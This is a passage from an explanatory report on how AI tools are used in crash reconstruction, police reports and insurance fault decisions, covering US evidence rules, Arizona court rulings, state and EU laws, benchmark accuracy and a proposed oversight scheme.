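In criminal cases, people other than the expert may also have to testify. In Smith v. Arizona (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a forensic expert may not tell the jury an absent analyst's findings as the basis for an opinion if the analyst made those findings for use in the prosecution. Furman (2026) writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that lower courts disagree about whether an expert can rely on such findings at all, and most appear to hold that an expert cannot. A technician who typed in the recorder data might therefore have to testify. Federal appeals courts have generally held that output generated by a machine alone is not a person's statement, so replacing the technician with a model could remove a witness the defence would have had the right to question.

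A diagram, an enhanced video or a replay can also be admitted as an exhibit. For the output of a computer process, a written certificate can replace live testimony about where it came from. Furman's committee, which drafts the federal evidence rules, points out that such a certificate establishes authenticity but not reliability. If a witness appears, that person may be an employee who pressed a button without knowing how the system works.

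Lawyers can also show a picture only to help explain testimony. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 107, in force since December 2024, such an illustrative aid is not evidence and normally stays out of the jury room. A replay like those Tokyo police are planning could illustrate speeds that an expert had calculated separately. The same replay would need much stronger support if a party offered it as proof of the speeds.

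To check an AI-assisted reconstruction, the opposing party needs the original photographs or footage, the prompt, the model version and every answer the model gave. If an expert asks the model for a speed three times, gets 76, 83 and 88 km/h, and reports only the 83, readers of the report cannot tell that the answers varied. Brady v. Maryland (1963) requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the defence. If the speed limit was 80 km/h, the 76 km/h answer would seem to qualify, but prosecutors can disclose it only if someone saved it.

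### Why few errors face a test at trial

In Missouri v. Frye (2012), the Supreme Court noted that guilty pleas account for 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state convictions. A defendant who pleads guilty gives up the chance to cross-examine the officer or the expert at trial. In United States v. Ruiz (2002), the Court held that, before a plea agreement, the Constitution does not require prosecutors to hand over material that would merely discredit their witnesses. A log showing that the software often misreads forms might count as such material.

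Drivers are also badly placed to spot a wrong speed. In the security-camera example, a wrong frame rate turned 69 km/h into 83 km/h. A driver who wasn't watching the speedometer might accept the higher figure, especially if going to trial risked a longer sentence. Kate Chatfield, who heads the California Public Defenders Association, says in a California Senate press release that police narratives too often become "the default truth". Ferguson argues in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate emerging practice* that courts and defence lawyers need to examine the new tools critically because the justice system depends so heavily on police reports.

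In civil cases, the cost of an independent expert is often what prevents a party from challenging a reconstruction. As an invented example, suppose a claim is worth $20,000, an independent reconstruction costs $8,000, and it would raise the claimant's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. The expected gain is 0.2 × $20,000 = $4,000, so hiring the expert loses money on average. With $100,000 at stake, the expected gain is $20,000, so the expert is worth paying for. An error in a small claim can therefore go uncorrected even when both sides have lawyers who could have exposed it.

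### Arizona's hearings on AI-drafted reports

A police report has the most influence early in a criminal case, when a judge must decide whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the suspect committed a crime. At that stage, the officer's written account may be the only information the judge has.

On 29 October 2026, an Arizona state trooper arrested a driver on suspicion of drunk driving after recording a speed of over 100 mph on a motorway. The trooper also reported a smell of alcohol, open containers and all six signs of intoxication in roadside tests, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026). The trooper's statement ended with a disclosure that Truleo, an AI tool, had helped generate it. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) quotes the rest of the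 disclosure, which attributed all the facts to the officer.

Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner of the Maricopa County Superior Court, released the driver. Fenzel could not tell whether AI had written some or all of the allegations, so could not determine probable cause. Fenzel did not find that anything in the report was false, and said the case could still go ahead. State police policy requires troopers to check a draft against body-camera footage and a supervisor to review it, but the disclosure Henderson quotes mentions neither check.

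In a second decision by Fenzel, the main problem was missing facts rather than disclosure. The case concerned a domestic dispute in Gilbert, where the officer had used Draft One, the Axon tool from the Manchester trial. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) reports that Fenzel rejected the most serious charge because the narrative lacked facts to support it. Fenzel found probable cause for the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because the report did not explain how much the AI had contributed.

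The county's prosecutors have since sent police a model disclosure. In substance, it describes AI as "solely an administrative writing aid", used for grammar, organisation and clarity, with all the facts coming from the officer's investigation. That may be accurate for a tool that tidies up an officer's own notes, but it would be a poor description of Draft One, which writes the first account from the body camera's audio. An officer who signed the disclosure for a Draft One report would give a defence lawyer an easy line of questioning, and the judge would still not know which sentences the software wrote.

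### State laws on AI-written reports

California and Utah require police to disclose AI use, but their laws cover different documents. The table compares California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, with the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 7 May 2025 |
| Documents covered | Reports with narratives that AI drafts from camera footage, audio or dictation | Police reports and other police records made wholly or partly with generative AI |
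| Disclosure | A set sentence and the name of every AI program | A disclaimer that the record contains AI content |
| Officer's certification | Has reviewed the report, and its facts are true and correct | Has read and reviewed the record for accuracy |
| First AI draft | Kept as long as the final report | No requirement |
| Audit trail | Who used the AI, and which footage it used | No requirement |

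California's stored draft is the more useful safeguard in a contested case. The EFF argues that it lets defence lawyers and judges see which parts of the final report came from the software. If the draft has the older car turning left and the officer corrected it, the change is evidence that the officer checked. The lawyer has a reason to ask how carefully the officer read the draft if the final report is identical to it. Under the law, the draft is not the officer's statement, which should make it harder to accuse an officer of changing their story.

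California's definition refers to systems that write narratives from recordings or dictation, so it may not cover a model that reads a paper crash form and returns a damage code, or one that draws a diagram from the officer's notes. Utah's law applies to any police record and defines generative AI to include systems that create images, so it would probably cover the diagram. Neither law requires police to keep the prompt or the model version, which an expert would need to repeat the result.

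Utah's law requiring disclosure of AI use in police reports took effect almost eight months before California's, although Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* calls California the first state to require it. CNA (2026), an American research organisation, compares the two states with Colorado and with Texas, which has emphasised public disclosure and due process. KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number of departments in Michigan that use AI to write reports.

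### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony. The party offering the expert must show that, more likely than not:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

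The judge decides this before the jury hears the opinion. Furman explains that a 2023 amendment put the standard of proof into the rule's text because many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury.

Courts judge whether a method is reliable using five factors from Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993): testing, peer review, error rate, operating standards and general acceptance. In Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999), a case about a fatal minivan crash caused by a tyre blowout, the Supreme Court extended this approach to engineers and other technical experts. Judges may adapt the factors to the evidence. An expert might, for instance, give a vision-language model (VLM) the footage and police file from the invented crash and simply adopt its answer of 83 km/h.

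The expert could test such a method by filming cars passing at known speeds, giving the clips to the same model with the same prompt, and comparing its answers with the known speeds. The studies described so far would be a poor substitute because Gan and colleagues removed speed questions from their video test, and Xu and colleagues tested recorder files only from rear-end crashes. A test of an earlier version of the model would also be weak evidence that the current version is reliable.

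Peer review can easily mislead a court here. Publication gives other specialists a chance to find flaws, but a published paper may show that a method works badly. Lu and colleagues published their diagram study in a journal, for example, and even the best model they tested usually missed the exact point of impact. A paper is also evidence only about the task it tested, so a paper on diagrams would not help an expert defend a speed estimate.

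For a speed, the error rate has to be in kilometres per hour. Suppose tests on similar footage found that the model's errors averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 5 km/h. If the errors follow a bell curve and no other evidence bears on the speed, the chance that a car measured at 83 km/h was really exceeding 80 is

Φ((83 − 80) / 5) = Φ(0.6) ≈ 0.73

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A probability of 73% could satisfy the civil standard of "more likely than not" but is far from proof beyond reasonable doubt. Reaching even 95% would take a measured speed of about 88 km/h. An expert who doesn't know the size of the model's errors can't do this calculation, and the jury has no way to tell how much the 83 is worth.

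Courts also ask whether written standards control how people use the method. For a VLM, these would have to specify the model version, the prompt, the images, the number of runs and how to handle runs that give different results. The five rules in Xu and colleagues' prompt are a start, but they don't cover most of this. The expert's professional accreditation doesn't replace such standards, because it covers the person, not the software.

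General acceptance depends on which group's acceptance counts. A judge would probably want to know whether reconstructionists and forensic video analysts accept such models for measuring speed, even if AI developers and claims departments use them every day.

On present evidence, an expert who adopts the model's speed figure would have little evidence to present on any of the five factors. The expert could avoid most of this problem by using the model only to suggest video frames and road marks, then checking them and calculating the speed with the ordinary formula. The opinion can still fail Rule 702 if the frame times are wrong, because a sound formula doesn't make up for bad data. The expert should also be able to say what the model might have missed, such as footage from a second camera.

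### A sharpened video and a chatbot's arithmetic

Some states use an older test, from Frye v. United States (1923), under which admissibility depends mainly on whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts a method. Courts in two of these states, Washington and New York, excluded or criticised AI-assisted evidence in 2024.

The Washington case, State v. Puloka, was a prosecution for a triple killing. A bystander's phone had recorded about ten seconds of the shooting. The jury could already see the original video, but the defence also wanted to show a sharpened version. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* explains that the defence expert considered the original blurry and low-resolution, and used Topaz Labs software to add clarity. The enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels, most of which the camera had never recorded.

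The judge excluded the AI-enhanced video. The software was popular with film-makers, but Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* notes that the judge treated forensic video analysts as the relevant community, and they had not accepted it. In the ruling, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024), the judge also warned of "a time-consuming trial within a trial" about how the model worked.

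The same problem would affect a speed measurement. At 83 km/h, a car moves about 77 cm during an exposure of one-thirtieth of a second, so its front wheel appears as a streak of that length. Sharpening software has to draw the wheel somewhere in the streak. In the invented crash, if it drew the wheel at opposite ends of the streak in the two frames, the calculated speed would change from 83 to about 80 or 86 km/h. The original looks worse, but its streaks show the analyst how uncertain the wheel's position is, and sharpening removes them.

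In the New York decision, Matter of Weber, a beneficiary accused a trustee of mismanaging a family trust. The beneficiary's damages expert had used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to cross-check calculations, but couldn't recall the prompts, identify the chatbot's sources or explain how it reached its answers. The judge asked Copilot the same investment question on three court computers and got three slightly different figures, between about $948,000 and $951,000.

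Those figures differ by only about 0.3%, far less than the uncertainty that friction adds to a skid calculation, so the difference would rarely matter in a crash case. It was more serious that nobody could reconstruct what the expert had asked or check how the chatbot had answered. The judge also found faults in the expert's damages analysis that had nothing to do with AI. The decision requires lawyers in that court to disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it and makes it subject to a Frye hearing. Both rulings come from trial-level courts, so other judges don't have to follow them.

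A later Arizona case shows how strongly a realistic video can affect a judge. According to ABC News, on 30 September 2026 the state's Court of Appeals ordered a new sentencing hearing for a man convicted of manslaughter. The victim's sister had shown an AI-generated video in which the dead man appeared to address the court, and the appeals judges found that considering it had made the sentencing fundamentally unfair. The video did not show how he died, but a convincing replay of a crash would raise a further problem, because jurors could mistake invented movements for recorded ones.

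### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies when an expert testifies. It is less clear what happens when a patrol officer testifies that a program estimated the car's speed at 83 km/h, or when a party files the printout with a certificate. In an abstract quoted by Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

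In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 to cover "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. If the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a person, the evidence would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that a plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but that software that searches the copy for patterns or relationships is doing an expert's work. By the same reasoning, a download from an event data recorder might need only a technician, but a model's identification of the record that belongs to the first impact would have to pass the reliability test.

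The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many objected to the phrase "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that the phrase literally covers any computer printout. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' association, was also critical in its comment, *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026). Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* lists overbreadth among its objections.

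Other critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI output without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth's argument is more convincing, since adding a reliability test where there is none can hardly make such evidence easier to admit. The critics would have a stronger case if judges came to treat the rule as official approval to do without an expert.

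The remaining dispute is whether the problem exists yet. The Department of Justice told the committee that parties are not yet offering AI evidence without experts, that judges can already demand an expert, and that it would prefer no rule. Owens replied that federal defenders are already seeing such evidence. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association agreed that the problem already exists, particularly in criminal cases.

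In May 2026, the committee revised the draft to refer to artificial intelligence, require advance notice to the other side and drop the exemption for simple instruments. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

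Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should ask whether the system has been validated in circumstances like those of the case, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether its output can be reproduced. In a side-impact case, the study by Xu and colleagues would not satisfy the first two criteria, because it tested the system only on rear-end crashes and was done by the team that built it. If a judge admits the output, the opposing party can't cross-examine the model, so the note suggests telling jurors not to assume that a result is reliable just because a machine produced it.

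The new definition may still be too broad. It covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives people have set. Read literally, that could include the airbag controller, where many event data recorders are housed, because it decides when to fire the airbag. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represented the Department of Justice, raised a similar concern about common technologies that combine AI with ordinary software.

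The committee did not publish the revised draft for comment. In June 2026 its parent committee sent the proposal back for more study, according to Proskauer. The evidence committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

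No version of Rule 707 is in force in late 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. The committee's timetable supports that estimate. Its members noted that a draft published in summer 2026 could not take effect before December 2028, so on the same schedule one published in summer 2027 would have to wait until December 2029.

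The committee is also holding back a separate draft on deepfakes, which could apply to a fabricated dashcam video. The party challenging a video would first have to produce evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the video was more likely than not authentic. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, only 15 had faced such a challenge. The draft would not address unintentional model errors, because an authentic diagram can still place a vehicle in the wrong lane.

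### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies as high-risk any AI system intended for police use in evaluating the reliability of evidence while investigating or prosecuting crimes. A model that checks a driver's statement against recorder data to judge whether it is believable fits that description well. The status of a model that draws a diagram or estimates a speed is less certain, because it produces new evidence rather than evaluating existing evidence.

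Another high-risk category covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, including when someone else uses it on the authority's behalf. This might include AI used by court-appointed reconstructionists, who are common in continental Europe. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Software that copies ticked boxes from a police form into a database might be exempt, but the developer has to document why.

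Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act specifically mentions that those overseeing the system should be aware of automation bias. Police forces that use the systems must assign trained staff to oversee them and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short if a crash comes to trial two years later, so a force would need to keep the logs longer to let the defence examine them.

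Evidence may still be admissible if these rules are broken. This depends on national law, so a court in one country may admit a speed estimate that a court in another would reject.

The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for this category, so a lawyer relying on them needs to check which timetable was in force when the police used the system. The 2024 text exempts systems already on the market before the start date until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

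## Fault and payment decisions in insurance claims

Insurers settle most crash claims without a trial, so no judge tests the evidence. A claims adjuster decides how the crash happened, how to divide the fault and how much to pay, often from the same police form and photographs that a reconstructionist would use. Insurers use AI in several parts of this process, but there is little public evidence that they let it divide the fault or that current models could do so reliably.

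### From the first call to a dispute

A claim starts with the first notice of loss, when a driver reports the crash. In February 2026 the US insurer Travelers announced that an AI voice assistant built on OpenAI's models was taking these calls for car damage, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Claim Assistant Now Taking Auto Damage Claims Calls at Travelers* (2026). The assistant answers questions about the policy, takes the claim and sends callers to a website where they can upload photographs and book repairs. Callers can ask for a person at any point. Errors can enter the file during this call. For example, if the software records "he pulled out" as "I pulled out", the file will name the wrong driver as the one who pulled out before anyone has looked at the cars.

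The adjuster then collects the police report, the drivers' statements, photographs and sometimes dashcam footage or a recorder download. The photographs are used to identify the broken parts, estimate the repair bill and work out how the crash happened. Aviva (2022), a large British insurer, announced that it would use image software from Tractable to help its engineers assess damage and estimate repairs. A program can correctly estimate the cost of repairing a crushed door without any information about who had right of way, so accurate repair estimates are no evidence that it can judge fault.

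The closest thing to a documented use of AI in dividing fault comes from *Rewiring the insurance claims journey with AI*, a case study by the consultancy McKinsey of its own client, Aviva. It describes more than 80 AI models in Aviva's claims work and credits them with helping claims teams decide faster, which suggests that people still made the decisions. Claims involving personal injury go to a person by default.

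After paying a claim, an insurer may try to recover the money from the other driver's insurer, and the two may go to arbitration if they disagree. A driver who disputes the result can complain to the insurer, then to a regulator or ombudsman, or sue.

Surveys give only a rough idea of how common AI is in claims work. In the *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the European Union's insurance authority, nearly two-thirds of the 347 responding insurers used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. The survey was not limited to motor insurance. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) reports that 64% of the uses are in internal work such as document analysis and data extraction, and a model extracting data could misread a damage code.

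### What a wrong fault share costs

Most US states reduce a driver's compensation in proportion to the driver's own fault. For a loss L and a fault share f,

recovery = L × (1 − f)

Suppose the driver of the older car in the invented crash has a $60,000 loss. The newer car pulled out of a side road, but the older car was going too fast, and an adjuster with the right facts assigns 40% of the fault to the older car's driver. That driver recovers $60,000 × 0.60 = $36,000.

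A model might misread the newer car's damage code as 10 instead of 11, which on New York's form moves the impact from the left door to the panel behind it. The newer car would then seem to have been nearly clear of the lane, suggesting that the other driver had more time to brake. If the adjuster raises the other driver's share to 55%, the recovery falls to $27,000. The 15-point rise is an assumption, because no formula turns a damage code into a fault share. Swapping the two vehicles could be worse, since it might exchange their shares and leave the other driver with 60%.

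The cost of the error depends on the state's law.

| Rule | Recovery at 40% fault | Recovery at 55% fault | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $36,000 | $27,000 | $9,000 |
| No recovery above 50% fault | $36,000 | $0 | $36,000 |
| No recovery with any fault | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Only a few places, including Virginia and Maryland, still use contributory negligence, which generally bars drivers from recovering anything if they were even slightly at fault. Under modified comparative fault with a 51% bar, the most dangerous errors are small ones near the threshold. On a $60,000 loss, a driver with 50% of the fault recovers $30,000, and a driver with 51% recovers nothing. Under pure comparative fault, each percentage point of fault reduces recovery by $600.

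The same error also changes the other driver's claim. If the driver of the newer car lost $20,000, that driver recovers nothing under the middle rule at 60% fault, but $11,000 at 45%.

### How accurately models divide fault

*TrafficRAG* (Li, Fu et al., 2026) describes a system that turns a crash video into text, looks up Chinese traffic law and similar past cases, and writes a report dividing the fault. Its fault shares were off by an average of 5.48 percentage points, compared with 7.31 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.74 for DeepSeek-V3.2. On a $60,000 claim under pure comparative fault, those errors would change the payment by roughly $3,300 to $6,400.

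Without the law or past cases, the system's average error was 31.81 points. Past cases alone reduced the error to 15.69 points, and the law alone reduced it to 23.58. The system evidently relies heavily on how officials divided fault in similar crashes, which could mislead it when a crash only looks similar. The researchers revised or excluded some ambiguous cases, which are the ones an adjuster would find hardest. The researchers say a person must review the output.

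In *Responsibility Distribution Estimation in Ego-View Accident Videos with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tamura and Shin (2026) gave GPT-5 ten frames from each dashcam video and written notes on the crash. GPT-5 picked the mainly responsible party in 89.0% of cases, and its estimates of fault shares were off by 12.1 percentage points on average. In about 21% of cases, it was off by more than 10 points. If half of those errors overstated the driver's share, about one in ten drivers with a true share of 40% would be placed above 50% and, in many states, lose the whole claim.

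An LLM produced the reference shares, so the test measures how well one model agrees with another. GPT-5's average error rose to 24.9 points with text alone, which Tamura and Shin take as proof that the video matters. But the text-only version also left out the notes on what caused the crash, so the comparison can't separate the effect of removing the video from the effect of removing the notes. Tamura and Shin rule out using their system for automated insurance decisions.

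A coarser scale can hide the error in the worked example altogether. In *AITP*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) asked models only whether one party was mainly responsible, both were equally responsible, or there was no crash. Their specially trained model was right on 72% of crash videos. General models with 8 to 16 billion parameters were right on 6% to 34%, mostly because they failed to notice the crash. A 40/60 split and a 55/45 split would probably both count as equal responsibility on this scale, so a model could make the $36,000 error and still be marked correct.

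*InsClaimBench* (2026) tests whether AI models can decide if a policy covers a claim and how much the insurer owes. It uses 3,780 synthetic claim files, 1,265 of them for motor insurance. Six models made the right decision on 76% to 87% of the motor claims. Across all types of insurance, every model did worst at establishing what had happened and what caused the loss, with 70% to 76% correct. Four human claims experts averaged 97.6% on a sample of the files.

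GPT-5.6 Sol got 95.48% of individual judgments right, but it got every judgment right in only 36.90% of claims. With about 23 judgments per claim, that is close to the 35% expected if errors were independent (0.9548²³ ≈ 0.35). In another 48.20% of claims, it reached the right payout decision despite at least one wrong judgment. A reviewer who checked only the decision would miss those errors, which would stay in the file and could affect a later dispute.

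### Why the error stays in the file

The driver in the worked example sees an offer and perhaps a percentage, but probably not the damage code. Since the driver really was going too fast, 55% may not seem outrageous.

An independent reconstruction costs $8,000, so paying for one to correct a $9,000 error is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 89%. If the driver could lose the full $36,000, a 22% chance is enough. Even then, the driver needs a reason to suspect a mistake before spending the money.

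A second insurer may not catch the error if the wrong code is in the police report. Both adjusters start from that report, so their agreement can look like independent confirmation. An arbitrator who relies on it may miss the error too. If only one insurer's software misread the form, the insurers are more likely to disagree, and someone may then check the photographs.

The word "fault" on an insurance record can also mislead. In a decision on a complaint against Aviva, the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service explains that a "fault" claim may only mean that the insurer hasn't resolved the claim or couldn't recover its costs from someone else. Drivers therefore can't tell from the label whether anyone found them to blame. The ombudsman also declined to consider the conduct of the other driver's insurer, which had disputed liability. An error in that insurer's file could be hard to challenge through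 a complaint like this one.

### The argument for automated handling

Human adjusters make mistakes too, and some take shortcuts. Verisk's *Winning the Conversation* says claims too often end in a 100/0 split when the facts support shared fault. Verisk sells software to fix this, so its account needs caution, but such errors would be large. An adjuster who put all the blame on the turning driver would pay the other driver $60,000 instead of $36,000, a $24,000 error compared with the $9,000 error under pure comparative fault. *The road to resolution*, by the consultancy PwC, also blames manual work for inconsistent outcomes and long processing times.

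*InsClaimBench* provides a rare measurement of how often human experts disagree. Two pairs of experts each received a different set of files, and the members of each pair judged the same files independently. They disagreed on nearly 9% of the judgments. The files were synthetic and tidy, so adjusters may disagree more on real ones. This disagreement does not show that a model would do better, since the experts were far more accurate than the models at establishing what had happened.

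The evidence on delay comes mainly from Aviva. McKinsey reports that the insurer's average time to assess liability in complex cases fell by 23 days and that complaints fell by 65%. McKinsey gives no comparison group, and Aviva also gave its staff more than 40,000 hours of training, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from AI. Still, 23 days is a long time to wait for a car, and sorting claims faster could save much of that time without a model deciding fault.

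Consistency also has a drawback. A tool that always misreads a faint 11 as 10 pushes every affected claim in the same direction, while different adjusters' mistakes partly cancel out across an insurer's claims. But a repeated error is easier to correct once someone finds it, because an insurer that kept its logs could search for every claim with the wrong code and reopen it.

### US rules

US states regulate insurance, and their commissioners work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In a model bulletin, NAIC (2023) reminds insurers that decisions made or supported by AI must comply with existing insurance law. The bulletin takes effect only in states that adopt it. Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* reports that 24 states had adopted it by spring 2025 and found no sign of significant enforcement. Insurers in those states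 should expect regulators to ask how they govern and document their AI.

Existing state rules on unfair claims practices typically forbid an insurer to refuse a claim without a reasonable investigation. An insurer that decided fault solely from an unchecked AI summary might break such a rule. An insurer that relied in good faith on a police report containing a wrong code probably would not, even though the driver would lose the same amount.

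Regulators are also testing a questionnaire, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, to examine how insurers use AI. Twelve states began a pilot in March 2026, and Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026) lists California, Florida and Pennsylvania among them. They are using the tool in examinations of insurers' finances and market conduct (NAIC, 2026). Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* describes a later expansion of the pilot. NAIC could consider adopting the tool in November 2026 at the earliest, according to Coverager (2026). A binding model law is further off. In late 2025 the commissioners had not decided whether to pursue one, and insurers opposed it, according to NAIC minutes (2025).

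Florida came closer to a specific rule on claims with the House's *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026), which would have barred insurers from denying a claim or reducing a payment based solely on AI. A qualified person would first have had to analyse the facts and the policy independently of the AI, then check the accuracy of its output. This order would have helped against automation bias, but the reviewer would have caught the wrong damage code only if they looked at the photographs as well as the form.

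The Florida House passed the bill on 5 March 2026, although AIF (2026), a business lobby, opposed it. The bill died in a Senate committee eight days later, according to FastDemocracy's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*.

California's insurance department is still gathering information on how insurers use and oversee AI. Insurers' answers are due on 30 December 2026, and the department will hold a public workshop on 15 December that covers human oversight, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

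Enforcement has so far addressed a related problem, the use of AI to review new customers. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's attorney general settled with the car insurer GEICO after an AI-enabled review led it to cancel a customer's policy without sufficient notice. The headline of Clark Hill's *Pennsylvania AG Settles with GEICO over Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) refers to claims handling, but the tool did not decide claims.

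### Motor claims under EU law

The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It does not include motor insurance or claims handling, so a model that helps an adjuster divide fault is not normally high-risk. Disputes may be an exception, because the category for courts also covers AI used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. This could include a model that helps an arbitrator interpret the facts of a crash.

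The Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE, 2025) told EIOPA that automated claims handling may also pose significant risks and affect how fairly insurers treat customers.

EIOPA's August 2025 opinion for national supervisors partly fills the gap. William Fry's *Integrating AI Systems* explains that the opinion covers insurance AI that the Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk. Motor claims models would normally fall into that group. According to DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025), the opinion adds no new rules but interprets existing ones, including the EU's data protection law. That law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. An insurer can't avoid the restriction by having an adjuster approve every result without really considering it.

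Older EU rules on motor insurance may help a driver more directly. They give an insurer three months to make a reasoned offer or, if it disputes liability or the amount, to give a reasoned reply to the points in the claim. If the insurer mentions an impact behind the door in its reply to the driver in the worked example, the driver can check this against a photograph of the newer car.

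## Oversight arrangements for different uses

A misread damage code would barely matter in a state database, but it could cost a driver thousands of dollars in an insurance claim or help convict someone in a prosecution. These uses need different safeguards, because a state agency can't afford to have people reread 150,000 reports a year, and a court shouldn't rely on a speed that nobody has checked.

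### What an error costs

If 1% of AI-assisted records were still wrong after review, a state with 150,000 crashes a year would have 1,500 wrong records. Errors scattered at random would hardly change the totals, and the agency could correct the database as long as it kept the original codes. Clustered errors are worse because they can mislead engineers about a specific site. At a junction with 12 crashes a year, putting four of them on the wrong approach could lead engineers to rebuild the wrong part, which would be expensive to undo.

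If errors affected 1% of 1,000 insurance claims, and each cost a driver $9,000, as the misread code does under pure comparative fault, ten drivers would lose a total of $90,000. The insurer can reopen a claim and pay the difference, but someone has to find the error first, and a driver who has signed a final settlement may have no right to more money.

Among 100 prosecutions, 1% is one defendant. Overturning a conviction can't give back the time a defendant spent in prison or a job they lost while awaiting trial.

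### A proposal for three uses

No published standard seems to cover all three uses, so the table sets out a worked proposal.

| | Statewide safety statistics | Insurance fault decision | Criminal prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an error be undone? | Yes, if the agency kept the original codes | Often, if someone finds it in time | Only partly |
| What the AI may do | Fill approved fields and flag mismatches | Extract facts, each with a link to the file | Suggest video frames, recorder files or codes for an expert to check |
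| What it may not do | Overwrite an official code | Propose a fault percentage | Write the first account or supply a speed |
| Who decides | A data manager, for each field | A claims adjuster, for each claim | A reconstructionist gives the opinion, and the court decides |
| What people check | A random sample and the flagged records | Every fact that could change the fault share | Every AI-assisted item, against the original |
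| What the system records | Model version, prompt, old and new codes | The same, plus the adjuster's first view and any change | The same for the expert, plus every output, including rejected ones |
| What stops its use | An audit above the error limit, or an unannounced update | A repeated error that affects fault | One unexplained error that matters to the case, or a missing log |

Test results support several of these limits. In Arkansas, the models rarely gave an answer for light or road surface, so an agency there has no reason to approve those fields for AI. Fault percentages are banned because the models' errors averaged 5 to 12 percentage points in published tests, and because an adjuster might start from the model's number. No published test measures how accurately a vision-language model estimates speed from crash footage, so the expert should calculate the speed with ordinary software.

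The safeguards vary in how much evidence supports them.

| Safeguard | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Local testing | Crash studies in which results changed with the task, the form and the definitions |
| Approval field by field | Direct evidence from the Arkansas and Texas coding tests |
| Human judgment before the AI output | Indirect evidence from medicine and memory research |
| A named, qualified person | Judgment and existing legal practice |
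| A fixed version, with retesting | Evidence that prompt changes alter results, but no measured crash-coding failure after an update |
| Saved prompts and drafts | Documented cases in which police could not trace AI use |
| Error reporting and notice | Judgment, partly modelled on forensic regulation |

How much error an agency tolerates before it stops using a tool is a policy choice. Bharati and colleagues say their Arkansas results can't justify using the models directly, partly because there is no threshold for acceptable error. An agency should set its limit before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to accept whatever the tool achieves.

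### Testing and approval before use

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the US Department of Justice test every AI product used for police reports, and every major update, and share the results with police agencies. The US standards institute NIST already runs a similar programme for facial recognition. The country has more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies, about three-quarters of them with fewer than 25 officers, and few could run such tests themselves.

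National testing can rule out a bad product, but it can't show how well a good one reads a particular state's form. A model that handles New York's damage codes may fail on another state's, and officers in one place may write about road conditions that officers elsewhere record only with a tick box. A local test should therefore use the agency's own past reports, including poor scans and short narratives.

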